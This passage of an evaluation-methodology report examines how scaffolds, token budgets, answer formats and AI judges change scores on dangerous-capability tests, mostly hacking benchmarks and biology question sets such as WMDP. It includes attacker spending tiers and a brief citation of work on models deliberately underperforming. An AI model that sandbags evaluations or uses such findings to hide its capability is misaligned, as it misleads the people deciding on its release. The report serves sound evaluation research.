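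But these gaps partly reflect the difference in tools. The gaps on the harder questions between the two scaffolds with the same tools were 26, 3 and 1 points, which fits the prediction well. Gemini's 11-point gap fits it less well. The GAIA study is therefore weaker evidence against the common belief than its headline result suggests.

Hu and colleagues found that whether better models gain less from elaborate scaffolds depends on the task. They did gain less when repairing known software problems. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 points with Claude 4 Sonnet. The stronger model's higher starting score doesn't explain the smaller gain, because the gain also shrank in log-odds, from 0.57 to 0.25.

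On open-ended tasks, such as writing a whole program, only the stronger models reliably benefited from the elaborate scaffold. Hu and colleagues suggest that companies may have trained models specifically on repair tasks, which would make the scaffold less helpful on those tasks.

*Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. On one measure of success, better models' results varied less between scaffolds, with a correlation of −0.73 (rough 95% interval −0.93 to −0.19). On the share of tasks completed with full marks, the correlation was +0.16 (−0.52 to 0.72). With only ten models, this second estimate is too imprecise to show whether better models vary more or less.

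Many tests of dangerous capabilities are closer to the open-ended tasks than to routine software repair, so a developer would be unwise to assume that a stronger model needs less work on its scaffold.

### Hacking tasks

Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, ran GPT-5 in three general coding scaffolds, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, on 104 web-hacking challenges. Each challenge hid a string that the model could obtain only by breaking in. Codex solved 70 challenges in each of two passes, compared with 57 and 54 for OpenCode and 58 and 46 for Pi. On average, Codex led OpenCode by 14 percentage points and Pi by 17, and its lead over each was significant in the first pass.

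All three scaffolds had the same spending limit, but Codex spent about 2.3 times as much as the others, which often ended their attempts sooner. Codex's lead may therefore come partly from its stopping rule. OpenAI makes both Codex and GPT-5, so the two may also work together unusually well.

The gaps were larger in *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 60 tasks requires a model to construct an input that makes a real program execute a particular piece of code, which is part of the work of finding software flaws. When models could check how close they were, Kimi-K2.6 succeeded on 35.0% of tasks in Claude Code, 16.7% in its own developer's scaffold and 3.7% in Terminus 2, a general scaffold. Qwen3.7-Max succeeded on 30.0% in Claude Code, 13.3% in its own developer's scaffold and 0% in Terminus 2.

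Each model attempted each task once, but noise can't explain differences of 30 points. If the two sets of attempts are independent, the 95% interval for Kimi's largest gap is about 18 to 44 points. Kimi typically made 242.5 tool calls per task in Terminus 2, compared with 68 in its developer's scaffold, so Terminus 2 wasn't simply less active. Terminus 2 may have been incompatible with some models, but it wasn't broken for all of them, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.7% in it.

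Other hacking studies found smaller or conflicting effects. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026), four scaffolds scored within 5 percentage points of one another on 33 challenges from the Cybench benchmark. Each challenge is worth 3 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites scores of 19.0% for the D-CIPHER scaffold and 13.5% for EnIGMA on NYU CTF Bench, another set of hacking challenges, and credits the difference to D-CIPHER's use of three agents. That explanation looks premature, because *CTFusion* (2026) tested both scaffolds with the same three models and found the opposite order, 16.3% for EnIGMA and 12.6% for D-CIPHER.

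These results are only a loose guide to biology. A scaffold probably matters little for multiple-choice questions and more when a model has to design DNA or program a robot. For example, a scaffold could automatically pass a robot's error messages back to the model, which a human assistant did in the test by Liu and colleagues.

### One scaffold for all models, or the best for each

Some evaluators propose running every model in the same scaffold, which prevents a developer from presenting a scaffold improvement as a better model. Zhang and colleagues accept this approach but warn that any standard scaffold suits some models better than others.

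One study found that changing the scaffold reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons. This is weak evidence that model rankings depend on the scaffold, because three random rankings of three models would produce that many reversals 47% of the time. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 combinations of model and scaffold and also found that the best scaffold depended on the model and the task. It used one run per task and did not fully match settings, so it can't show that the scaffolds caused the differences.

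Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best models can do. The second aim matters more near a capability threshold, because an attacker can choose the scaffold. An evaluator who used only Terminus 2 for the SWE-Test tasks would have concluded that Qwen3.7-Max could do none of them, although it could do 30% in Claude Code.

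Tuning a scaffold for each model risks fitting the scaffold to the test. A sensible compromise is to run every model in one common scaffold, to keep results comparable, and then try two or three strong alternatives, choosing the best one on half of the tasks and measuring it on the other half. The evaluator can use the score from the second half for the threshold decision. Testing several scaffolds under equal limits is feasible for hacking tasks. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tested four, allowing $10 and 90 minutes per attempt.

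A determined attacker might still build a better scaffold. Dhakal and colleagues estimate how much better by comparing plain Codex with published results for specialised hacking scaffolds. One was 9.6 points ahead with GPT-5, and another was 5.2 points ahead with GPT-5.2. These figures are approximate because the specialised scores came from other papers with different budgets. Plain Codex scored slightly higher than both when a challenge counted as solved if either of two passes succeeded, so extra attempts can make up for a less specialised scaffold.

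## The token budget

Evaluators can spend more tokens on a task by allowing extra attempts or by letting a single attempt run longer. The most detailed evidence on how much either raises scores comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Much of this evidence concerns hacking, unlike most of the evidence on scaffolds.

### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

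Every step a model takes uses tokens, and longer tasks take more steps. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in summer 2026, reports the fewest tokens with which any model had solved each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. This minimum was roughly proportional to the time a skilled person needs raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A token cap therefore doesn't affect short tasks but stops the model partway through long ones, including any it could have finished with more tokens.

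Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend. AISI also gives a rule of thumb (thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week), but it rises much more steeply than AISI's own exponent implies. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so by that exponent an hour-long task should take at most about 60 times as many tokens, whereas the rule gives about a thousand times as many. This makes the rule a poor basis for setting evaluation budgets.

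### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator can use 50 million tokens on one attempt or on ten attempts of 5 million each. If the task needs 20 million, all ten short attempts will fail. If it needs only 3 million but the model goes wrong nine times out of ten, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. In a single long attempt, the extra tokens help only if the model notices its mistake and starts again.

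*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), an AISI study, compared the two approaches on five general benchmarks. Splitting the largest budget into ten attempts raised success rates by 19 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam and 28 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. The gain was only 3 to 6 points on the three benchmarks where the model works step by step on a computer. On those three, one long attempt did better until the total budget reached at least 5 million tokens, and at least 23 million on one of them. The comparison left out hacking tasks, but these also unfold step by step, so they probably need long attempts too.

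Counting ten attempts as a success when any one succeeds makes sense only if the user can tell which one worked. A hacker usually can, by running each attack and seeing whether it works. Someone with ten draft protocols for growing a virus would have to test them in a laboratory to find out.

### Gains on hacking tasks

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks without active defenders. One range requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The 59% is presumably relative, because a gain of 59 percentage points would mean about 19 more steps on the corporate network, which is hard to believe when the best single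 run completed 22. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens, so a 59% gain would bring its average to about 15.6. The typical gain is smaller, since 59% is the largest AISI saw.

Later models finished the corporate attack, but none did so with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a 10-million-token cap would have reported that no model could complete it.

AISI also has a set of shorter, self-contained hacking tasks. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reported that models solved about 8% of these tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the budget.

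*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured the effect of budgets set in dollars on 39 Cybench challenges. It let most models spend up to $2.10 per attempt, then recalculated the scores as if each attempt had stopped at $0.80. The larger budget raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 18.8 points (95% interval 10.3 to 29.1), DeepSeek v4 Flash's by 10.3 points (4.3 to 17.1) and that of GPT-5.5, which had already solved most of the challenges for less than $0.80, by 2.6 points (0 to 6.0). On a test of investigating past attacks, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget raised its score by only 0.9 points (−4.9 to 6.9).

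### Gains on general benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on the five general benchmarks with far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The models could summarise their earlier work when it grew too long and submit up to 999 answers. The table compares scores at the study's budget with scores at the usual budget, or at the upper end of the usual range where practice varies. The ± figures appear to show how much the gain varied between models.

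| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

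The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the starting budgets were already high. AISI's summer article reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The effect of a larger budget therefore depends on the starting cap and the length of the tasks, and a designer needs to know the gain for that combination. METR's finding that quadrupling Claude Code's budget barely changed its time horizon fits this pattern if the original budget was already large enough for METR's tasks.

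The plateau on HealthBench is real, since all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. Results on Humanity's Last Exam support this. Models that received feedback on whether each answer was right gained 25.2 points from resubmitting, compared with 9.3 points for models that didn't.

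None of these studies tested models on dangerous biology. The token budget, like the scaffold, may matter less for written questions than for designing DNA, where software can report errors.

### From hours of work to months of progress

AISI estimates that the best models' 80% time horizon on its shorter hacking tasks is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million, seven times as long. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the horizon measured with 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a sevenfold increase (2.8 doublings) takes about 13 months.

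AISI also found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Dividing the 4.7-month doubling time by 1.6 gives 2.9 months. At that rate, 2.8 doublings take about 8 months.

The horizon measured with the small budget would take thirteen months to reach 14 hours. Given the large budget, the best models would have had a horizon of 2 hours eight months ago. A regulator who sees only the small-budget figure is in effect seeing what a user with 50 million tokens per task could do eight months earlier.

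Both calculations assume steady exponential progress. Leaving out any one model changes the 4.7-month doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and the 13-month result to between 11.5 and 14. But Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend, so 4.7 months may now be too long. The 60% figure covers only the past year, while the 4.7-month estimate goes back to late 2024. If the small-budget doubling time over the past year was four months, the two results become about 11 and 7 months.

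The horizons are less certain. Only six tasks in the set take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12, so 14 hours is an extrapolation. In May, AISI wrote that without the 2.5-million-token cap, models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. Its later estimate uses a penalised regression, which keeps the horizon finite but makes it depend partly on the penalty.

The 80% horizon of 2 hours is also odd, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token cap. Failures on shorter tasks may have lowered the fitted curve, or the figure may describe the general trend rather than the best model. Either way, the budget may have lengthened the best model's horizon by less than a factor of seven.

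A separate study by Lyptus Research suggests the effect is nonetheless large. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that raising the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, or about 10 months of progress at the 5.7-month doubling time Lyptus estimated.

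### Why the error can grow as models improve

Older models often lost track of what they had tried, or did not recover from mistakes, so with extra tokens they mostly repeated the same behaviour. AISI and Irregular found that models released since about November 2025 make better use of long attempts. McFadyen and colleagues analysed six benchmarks, including the shorter hacking tasks. Newer models could solve more of the tasks on all six, solved them more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens per solved task on only four.

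A small cap hides much of this improvement, so the measured rate of progress depends on the cap. The horizon doubles every 4.7 months with the small budget and every 2.9 months with the large one. At those rates, the ratio between the two horizons would nearly triple every year.

Not all the evidence points this way. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the largest useful budget has grown over time, but the gain per token shows no consistent trend. On Cybench, GPT-5.5 scored highest of the models Kassianik and colleagues tested and gained little from the larger budget. The error should eventually shrink on a fixed set of tasks, because better models solve nearly everything within the token cap, but it grows when evaluators move to longer tasks and keep the old cap.

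### The case for low caps

AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap for its trend line, though it acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. A constant cap makes new results comparable with old ones, and a low cap keeps success rates far enough below 100% for a time horizon to be measurable. Results under a low cap also show what someone with little money could do with a model.

Cost is a weaker reason to limit tokens on hacking tasks of this kind. In the work with Irregular, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, and none cost more than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would therefore cost about $3,550 per model, which is little to spend on a decision about whether to release it. The cost rises when evaluators also vary the scaffold and prompt, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of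 tokens. The tool it describes stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough, and it saved 57% to 97% of planned runs on public benchmarks. It would probably save less in an evaluation with only five attempts per task.

Another objection is that a huge budget measures persistence rather than skill. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of breaking encryption schemes, raising the time limit from 2 to 16 hours increased Claude Mythos 5's successes on one group of tasks from 42 to 47 out of 49. The extra time let the model build and run its attacks but gave it no new ability to find weaknesses. That distinction matters for claims about mathematical insight but much less for claims about harm, since a slow attack can still succeed.

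### Reporting a curve

A capability curve shows the score at every budget up to the largest one tested. An evaluator can draw it from a single set of runs with a large cap by recording how many tokens each successful attempt used before succeeding. Suppose six of ten attempts succeed, after 0.5, 2, 4, 9, 20 and 45 million tokens (invented figures). The score is 20% with 2.5 million tokens, 40% with 10 million and 60% with 50 million. The evaluator can still use the 2.5-million-token score for comparison with older models. Scores at small budgets may be slightly too low, because a model that knew it had few tokens might use them more efficiently.

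These curves usually have a logarithmic budget axis, and Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that a straight line on such a chart means the number of tokens needed for each further point grows exponentially. If going from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens adds 3 points, so does going from 25 million to 50 million, which takes ten times as many additional tokens.

Few developers publish such curves, and many don't state the cap. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 42 gave no token limit. Anthropic reported a limit of 3 million tokens per trial when it tested whether models could turn Firefox security patches into working attacks, but readers can't tell from that limit how many more attacks a larger one would have produced. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown calls for curves instead of single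 scores and for preparedness frameworks that account for realistic high-budget use.

Evaluators still have to decide at what token budget the curve can end. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which extra tokens no longer bring harder tasks within a model's reach. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat when its slope over the last doubling of the budget is below 1 point per tenfold increase. By this rule, all ten models they examined on the shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. But the rule is very sensitive, because with 71 tasks and five attempts at each, two successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens are enough to count a model as still improving.

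A better rule would depend on the capability threshold. A model that scores 20% and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens would need about 1,000 times as many tokens to reach a 50% threshold, assuming that the slope stays the same. It would need only about three times as many to reach a 25% threshold, and in that case the evaluator should keep raising the budget.

Irregular proposes looking at cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to hopeless attempts. The budget where it is lowest is sensible for someone who wants the most successes for their money. But that budget can be too small for the hardest tasks, which may be the most important ones in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

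### What an attacker could spend

James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, sorts attackers into five tiers by how much money they can spend, from under $1,000 to over $10 million. Of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, by contrast, spent about $69 million in today's money on its sarin programme.

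At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, $1,000 buys 100 attempts of up to 50 million tokens each, and $50,000 buys 5,000. At the same rate, 2.5 million tokens cost about 50 cents, so a cap that low doesn't represent any plausible attacker's financial limit. AISI also found that the gains from spending more tokens on its cyber ranges required no particular technical sophistication from the operator.

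Attackers face limits besides the price of tokens. An AI company can close a suspicious account, but this doesn't affect attackers who run an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on their own hardware. Attackers also have other expenses, and a real target may notice repeated attempts.

*A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) gives a rare measurement of how many tokens an intruder might use. Testers playing a determined intruder used 591 million tokens over 283 hours and recorded 93 hits, or about 6 million tokens per hit. The total is about 12 times AISI's 50-million-token limit, but it covers a whole campaign, so it doesn't mean that every task needs a cap that high.

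An evaluator should therefore estimate how much the attacker in the threat model could spend on tokens, then divide that sum between longer attempts and more attempts in whichever way gives the higher success rate. An evaluator may easily be able to afford a lone criminal's budget. A state could outspend any evaluator, so unless the curve has flattened, the score is only a lower bound on the success rate a state could achieve.

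## Prompt wording, answer format and scoring

Even when a model answers each question in a single response, as in many biology tests, its score can depend on the wording of the prompt, the answer format and the scorer, which may be a person, a program or another AI model.

Changes to a question's wording, answer format and scorer differ greatly in the size of their effects, though people often call all three "prompt sensitivity". Suppose a test includes a question about the temperature at which an enzyme works best. Replacing "Answer the question" with "Please respond to the following" changes the wording. Removing the four temperatures the model could choose from changes the format. Replacing a program that checks for "37 °C" with an AI judge that also accepts "body temperature" changes the scorer.

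### Rewording the prompt

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues reported that formatting choices alone could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of this kind of sensitivity came from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt. On multiple-choice questions, their traditional scorer ignored the model's written answer and compared the probabilities the model gave to the options. With that scorer, Gemma 2, a small open-weight model, scored between 25% and 90% on a set of science questions depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an AI judge read the written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

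The scorer can be an ordinary program instead of an AI model. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the AI judge's.

A model's average score can stay stable across prompts while its individual answers change. Human annotators checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 hard science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark. The model was consistently right or wrong under all 12 prompts on only 52% of the questions. The gains and losses mostly cancelled out, but they might not in an evaluation with a handful of tasks.

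Newer models also seem fairly insensitive to wording. Messing found that average accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) reworded each of 436 problems five times and found no significant change for any model. But Messing cites a 2026 study that attributes nearly half of the variance in performance to changes that preserve a question's meaning. That result is hard to compare with the others because a share of variance doesn't convert directly into percentage points.

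A new prompt can have a large effect if it changes the task. Messing tried a fifth prompt that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the length limit then cut off many answers. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of error variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. In one of Gringras's experiments, six models reviewed their answers under instructions of varying strictness. Strict instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy on a test of social bias by 2.3 to 22.0 points, partly because models more often answered "unknown" when the passage contained the answer. Strict instructions to look for misconceptions raised accuracy on a test of common misconceptions by 0.4 to 18.7 points. These instructions change the task, so their effects shouldn't count as sensitivity to wording.

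For recent models, prompt wording is probably a minor threat to validity as long as every version of the prompt asks for the same thing and the scorer accepts any correct answer.

### How answer options change scores

The simplest effect of answer options is that they let a model guess. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of four-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Solving for *k* gives the usual correction:

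*k* = (score − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4)

On a four-option multiple-choice test, a score of 55% corresponds to knowing 40% of the answers if the model guesses at random on the rest. This correction for guessing is too small if the model can rule out some of the options, because a model that eliminates two of the four will guess right half the time.

Options can also show a model that its answer is wrong. Ran and colleagues compared six models' results on 670 four-option problems in atmospheric science with and without the options. Without the options, the models had to write a program that calculated the answer. Ran and colleagues corrected for guessing and accepted any calculated answer within 20% of the right one, but scores were still 20 to 39 points higher with options. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.7% with them and 61.9% without. Models often calculated a badly wrong number and then picked the nearest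 option.

Faulty answer keys caused part of this gap, and excluding the affected problems reduced it to between 12 and 27 points. Having to write a program may also have held back the weaker models. This requirement probably mattered little for the stronger ones, which did about equally well with and without code on a separate set of problems.

Correcting for guessing makes less difference for strong models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that removing the answer options from GPQA Diamond questions lowered the average score across 11 models from 66% to 51% and the best score from 91% to 77%. Correcting the multiple-choice scores for guessing lowers the average to about 55% and the best to about 88%. Guessing could therefore explain most of the average drop but only about a fifth of the drop in the best score, and the best models are the ones most likely to be near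 a capability threshold.

Answer format can change models' scores without changing their ranking. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared 850 pairs of answers to news questions, with and without answer options. Scores were lower without options, but the models ranked the same. A developer who only wants to know which model is better could use either format, but the choice matters when comparing a score with a threshold.

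Answer options don't always help models. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven models on six medical cases, with and without multiple-choice options, and the pass-or-fail verdict changed in 16 of 42 comparisons. Ten of these changes favoured open answers and six favoured multiple choice. The paper treats the interval for the share of changed verdicts, 25% to 53%, as proof that format matters. But some verdicts would probably also change if the test were repeated in the same format, so the interval should be compared with that rate of change rather than with zero. The evidence is more convincing for one case, which only one of the seven models passed with options and all seven passed without them.

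### The matched format experiment

Gringras tested format separately from the main comparison of scaffolds. Five models answered 220 questions in both formats, each under two setups, for 4,400 answers. The table gives the percentage of safe or correct answers. Gringras calculated the differences before rounding.

| Benchmark | Questions | With options | Without options | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
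| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Without answer options, the models looked safer but less knowledgeable. MMLU is the closest of the five to a dangerous-capability evaluation because it tests knowledge. Correcting for guessing would reduce its gap from 9.2 to 4.3 points. Three of its questions also referred to the missing options, and excluding those questions reduced the uncorrected gap from 8.8 to 6.0 points in the setup without a scaffold.

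Some of these samples are very small. The interval for the ten questions about AI runs from −16 to +15 points. If the 30 TruthfulQA questions vary as much, the margin of error there is about 9 points, so the 5.7-point difference could be chance. The sycophancy difference is too large to be chance, but it ranged from 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 to 32.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. The model that best resisted sycophancy was GPT-5.2 with options and Opus without them.

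The scorer changed along with the format. A program extracted the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers, while an AI judge marked the open ones. Lenient judging could explain the whole sycophancy gap only if the judge had passed about 30% of the sycophantic answers. That seems high, but Gringras can't rule it out. An audit found no lenient verdicts among 30 answers about social bias, but the auditor was also an AI model and didn't check the sycophancy answers.

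Evaluators could separate the two effects by adding a third condition, in which they show the model the options but ask for a written answer, which the AI judge marks. Comparing these answers with the letter answers would measure the effect of the scorer, and comparing them with the answers given without options would measure the effect of the format.

### A scaffold that hides the options

The main experiment, with 60,112 scored answers from six models, shows how a scaffold can change the format unintentionally. Without a scaffold, 75.9% of answers were safe or correct. The rate was 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the scaffold that adds a critic, both equivalent to no scaffold within Gringras's 2-point margin. With map-reduce, the scaffold that splits up the question, the rate fell to 68.6%. That drop of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1) is about one extra failure per 14 questions.

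Map-reduce lowered scores by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA and 8.3 on BBQ, but raised them by 6.7 points on a test of whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones that look harmful. Averaged over the benchmarks, Opus lost 15.5 points and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1, while Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro gained slightly. Gringras built the software mainly with Opus, which might have affected that model's results, but scores still fell by 5.6 points with Opus excluded.

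Gringras traced what each call received and found signs of answer options in only 8 of 423 calls that worked on part of a question. In the final call, the model received the full question again and had to choose an option using earlier answers, most of which had been produced without the options. This may be why map-reduce lowered scores on TruthfulQA, even though models did slightly better on that benchmark with fully open answers.

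Gringras then included the answer options in every call on 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ. This recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models but none of it for Llama 4. The new prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, which may explain some of the recovery.

These are safety benchmarks, so the effect may differ in size on tests of dangerous capabilities. But the mechanism could affect any multiple-choice test run through a scaffold that divides up the work.

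### Errors by programs and AI judges

A scoring program can make large errors that look like real findings. One of Gringras's programs counted the pronoun "I" as an answer letter, which contributed to an apparent 48-point gap between two agent frameworks. Fixing the bug reduced the gap to 15 points. In another case, scoring the last answer in a response instead of the first raised Llama 4's score on BBQ from 76.7% to 93.0%, because the model often mentioned several answers before giving its final one. Gringras found the first bug by reading the raw answers, which any evaluator can do.

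Keyword searches are also unreliable for judging refusals. On 11,622 responses, a keyword scorer and an AI judge agreed only modestly beyond chance (a kappa of 0.35). According to Gringras, the keyword scorer would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The keyword scorer flagged information leaks in 39.3% of a scaffold's intermediate answers, while the AI judge flagged them in 4.4%.

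AI judges make mistakes too. Suppose a judge passes a correct answer with probability *s* and a wrong one with probability *f*. If the true success rate is *p*, the measured rate is

measured rate = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

If a judge correctly passes 95% of successful answers (*s*) and wrongly passes 5% of failed ones (*f*), a true success rate of 50% is measured as 50%, but a true rate of 10% is measured as 14%. A judge that is right 95% of the time can therefore overstate a low success rate by 40%.

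If *s* and *f* are the same under two settings, judge errors only shrink the measured difference between the settings, here to 90% of its true size. If *s* or *f* differs between the settings, judge errors can produce a measured difference when the true rates are equal. For example, if the true rate is 10% under two scaffolds, but one produces more confident wrong answers and so raises *f* from 5% to 15%, its measured rate is 9 points higher.

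Experts have to grade a sample of answers to estimate *s* and *f*. Hardy and Kim's study of mathematics lessons showed that agreement among AI judges isn't enough. Gringras's two main judges agreed on 94.7% of the verdicts compared, but two judges that make the same mistakes might agree as often.

The choice of judge can matter much more than the wording of its prompt. With three judges and 141 responses from a general safety benchmark, Messing found that the choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the error variance in the average score, while prompt wording alone contributed less than 0.5%. The interaction between judge and wording contributed another 12.4%.

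Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, found a similar pattern in over a million scores from four open-weight judges. Writing the instructions in the language of the answer raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 on a five-point scale, but lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32 for the same answers. A prompt that works well for one judge may therefore work badly for another. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents' tool use, the structure of the judge's prompt changed agreement by more than 5 points for one pairing of judge and model, but the effect varied by pairing.

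When several judges grade an answer, the rule for combining their verdicts can change the result. In the GPQA experiment without answer options, all 18 models failed the same 3 of 79 questions when one judge's approval was enough to pass an answer, and the same 19 when every judge had to approve.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking a judge's consistency before comparing it with people. The check adds typos, line breaks and synonyms to the judge's prompt and accepts the judge only if a measure of its consistency varies by less than 10%. This is an easy way to reject erratic judges, but a judge that is consistently wrong will pass.

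### Why a 7-point drop explains only 0.5% of the variance

Gringras reports that scaffold choice explains only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes. This is consistent with map-reduce's 7.3-point drop, although the two figures seem to conflict.

Averaged over the four conditions, 73.65% of answers passed. If each answer is scored 0 or 100, the variance of a single answer is 73.65 × 26.35, or about 1,941. If three conditions had the same pass rate and the fourth were 7.3 points lower, the variance between conditions would be 7.3² × 1/4 × 3/4, or about 10. That is about 0.5% of the variance of a single answer.

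The share is small because individual yes-or-no answers vary so much. Even a factor that splits the answers into halves with pass rates of 40% and 60% explains only 4% of the variance.

An evaluation score averages many answers. With 500 independent answers, the variance from noise falls from 1,941 to 3.9, while the variance from scaffold choice stays at 10, which is 72% of the combined variance. Messing's 43.8% for judges is a share of the variance of an average, whereas Gringras's 0.5% for scaffolds is a share of the variance of single answers. Comparing them directly would make judges look almost 90 times as important as scaffolds, which neither study shows.

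Variance shares also exaggerate the ratios between effects because they use squared differences. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance, 33 times as much as the scaffold, but in points a typical difference between benchmarks was only about six times as large as one between scaffolds. The benchmarks also measure different things, so the difference between them is not an error. The scaffold's 0.5% share leaves out interactions. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst of the four conditions were 47.5 points apart. A designer should therefore rank threats by their effect in points on the score used for the decision.

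Gringras also estimated how reliably an average over the four benchmarks ranks models. The result, 0.251, means that only about a quarter of the variance in models' average scores reflects differences that would persist with other benchmarks and scaffolds. The estimate is low mainly because a model that does well on one benchmark may do badly on another. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises it to 0.58. Neither figure measures the reliability of any single benchmark.

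The interval around 0.251 runs from 0 to 0.879, so the average could be useless for ranking models or quite good. Gringras calculated the interval with a bootstrap that resampled the five models in the analysis. This allows only 126 different combinations, so the interval is rough. The interval supports Gringras's advice not to base release decisions on the combined score only because the score's reliability is unknown, since Gringras has not shown it to be low.

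### Biology questions

Gringras did not test biological, chemical or cyber capabilities, and says extending the work to such areas is the highest priority. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, covers all three. It has 1,273 biology, 408 chemistry and 1,987 cyber questions, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026).

Many of the biology questions can be answered from the answer options alone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) showed three models only the options and excluded the questions that all three answered correctly. This removed about 32% of the questions and left 868. If the models guessed independently, all three would be right by luck less than 2% of the time. But if they shared a habit, such as always choosing the longest option, they could all be right by luck 25% of the time. The share of questions whose options really give away the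 answer is therefore probably between about 9% and 31%. A model that used every such clue and otherwise guessed at random would score between 32% and 48% without knowing any biology.

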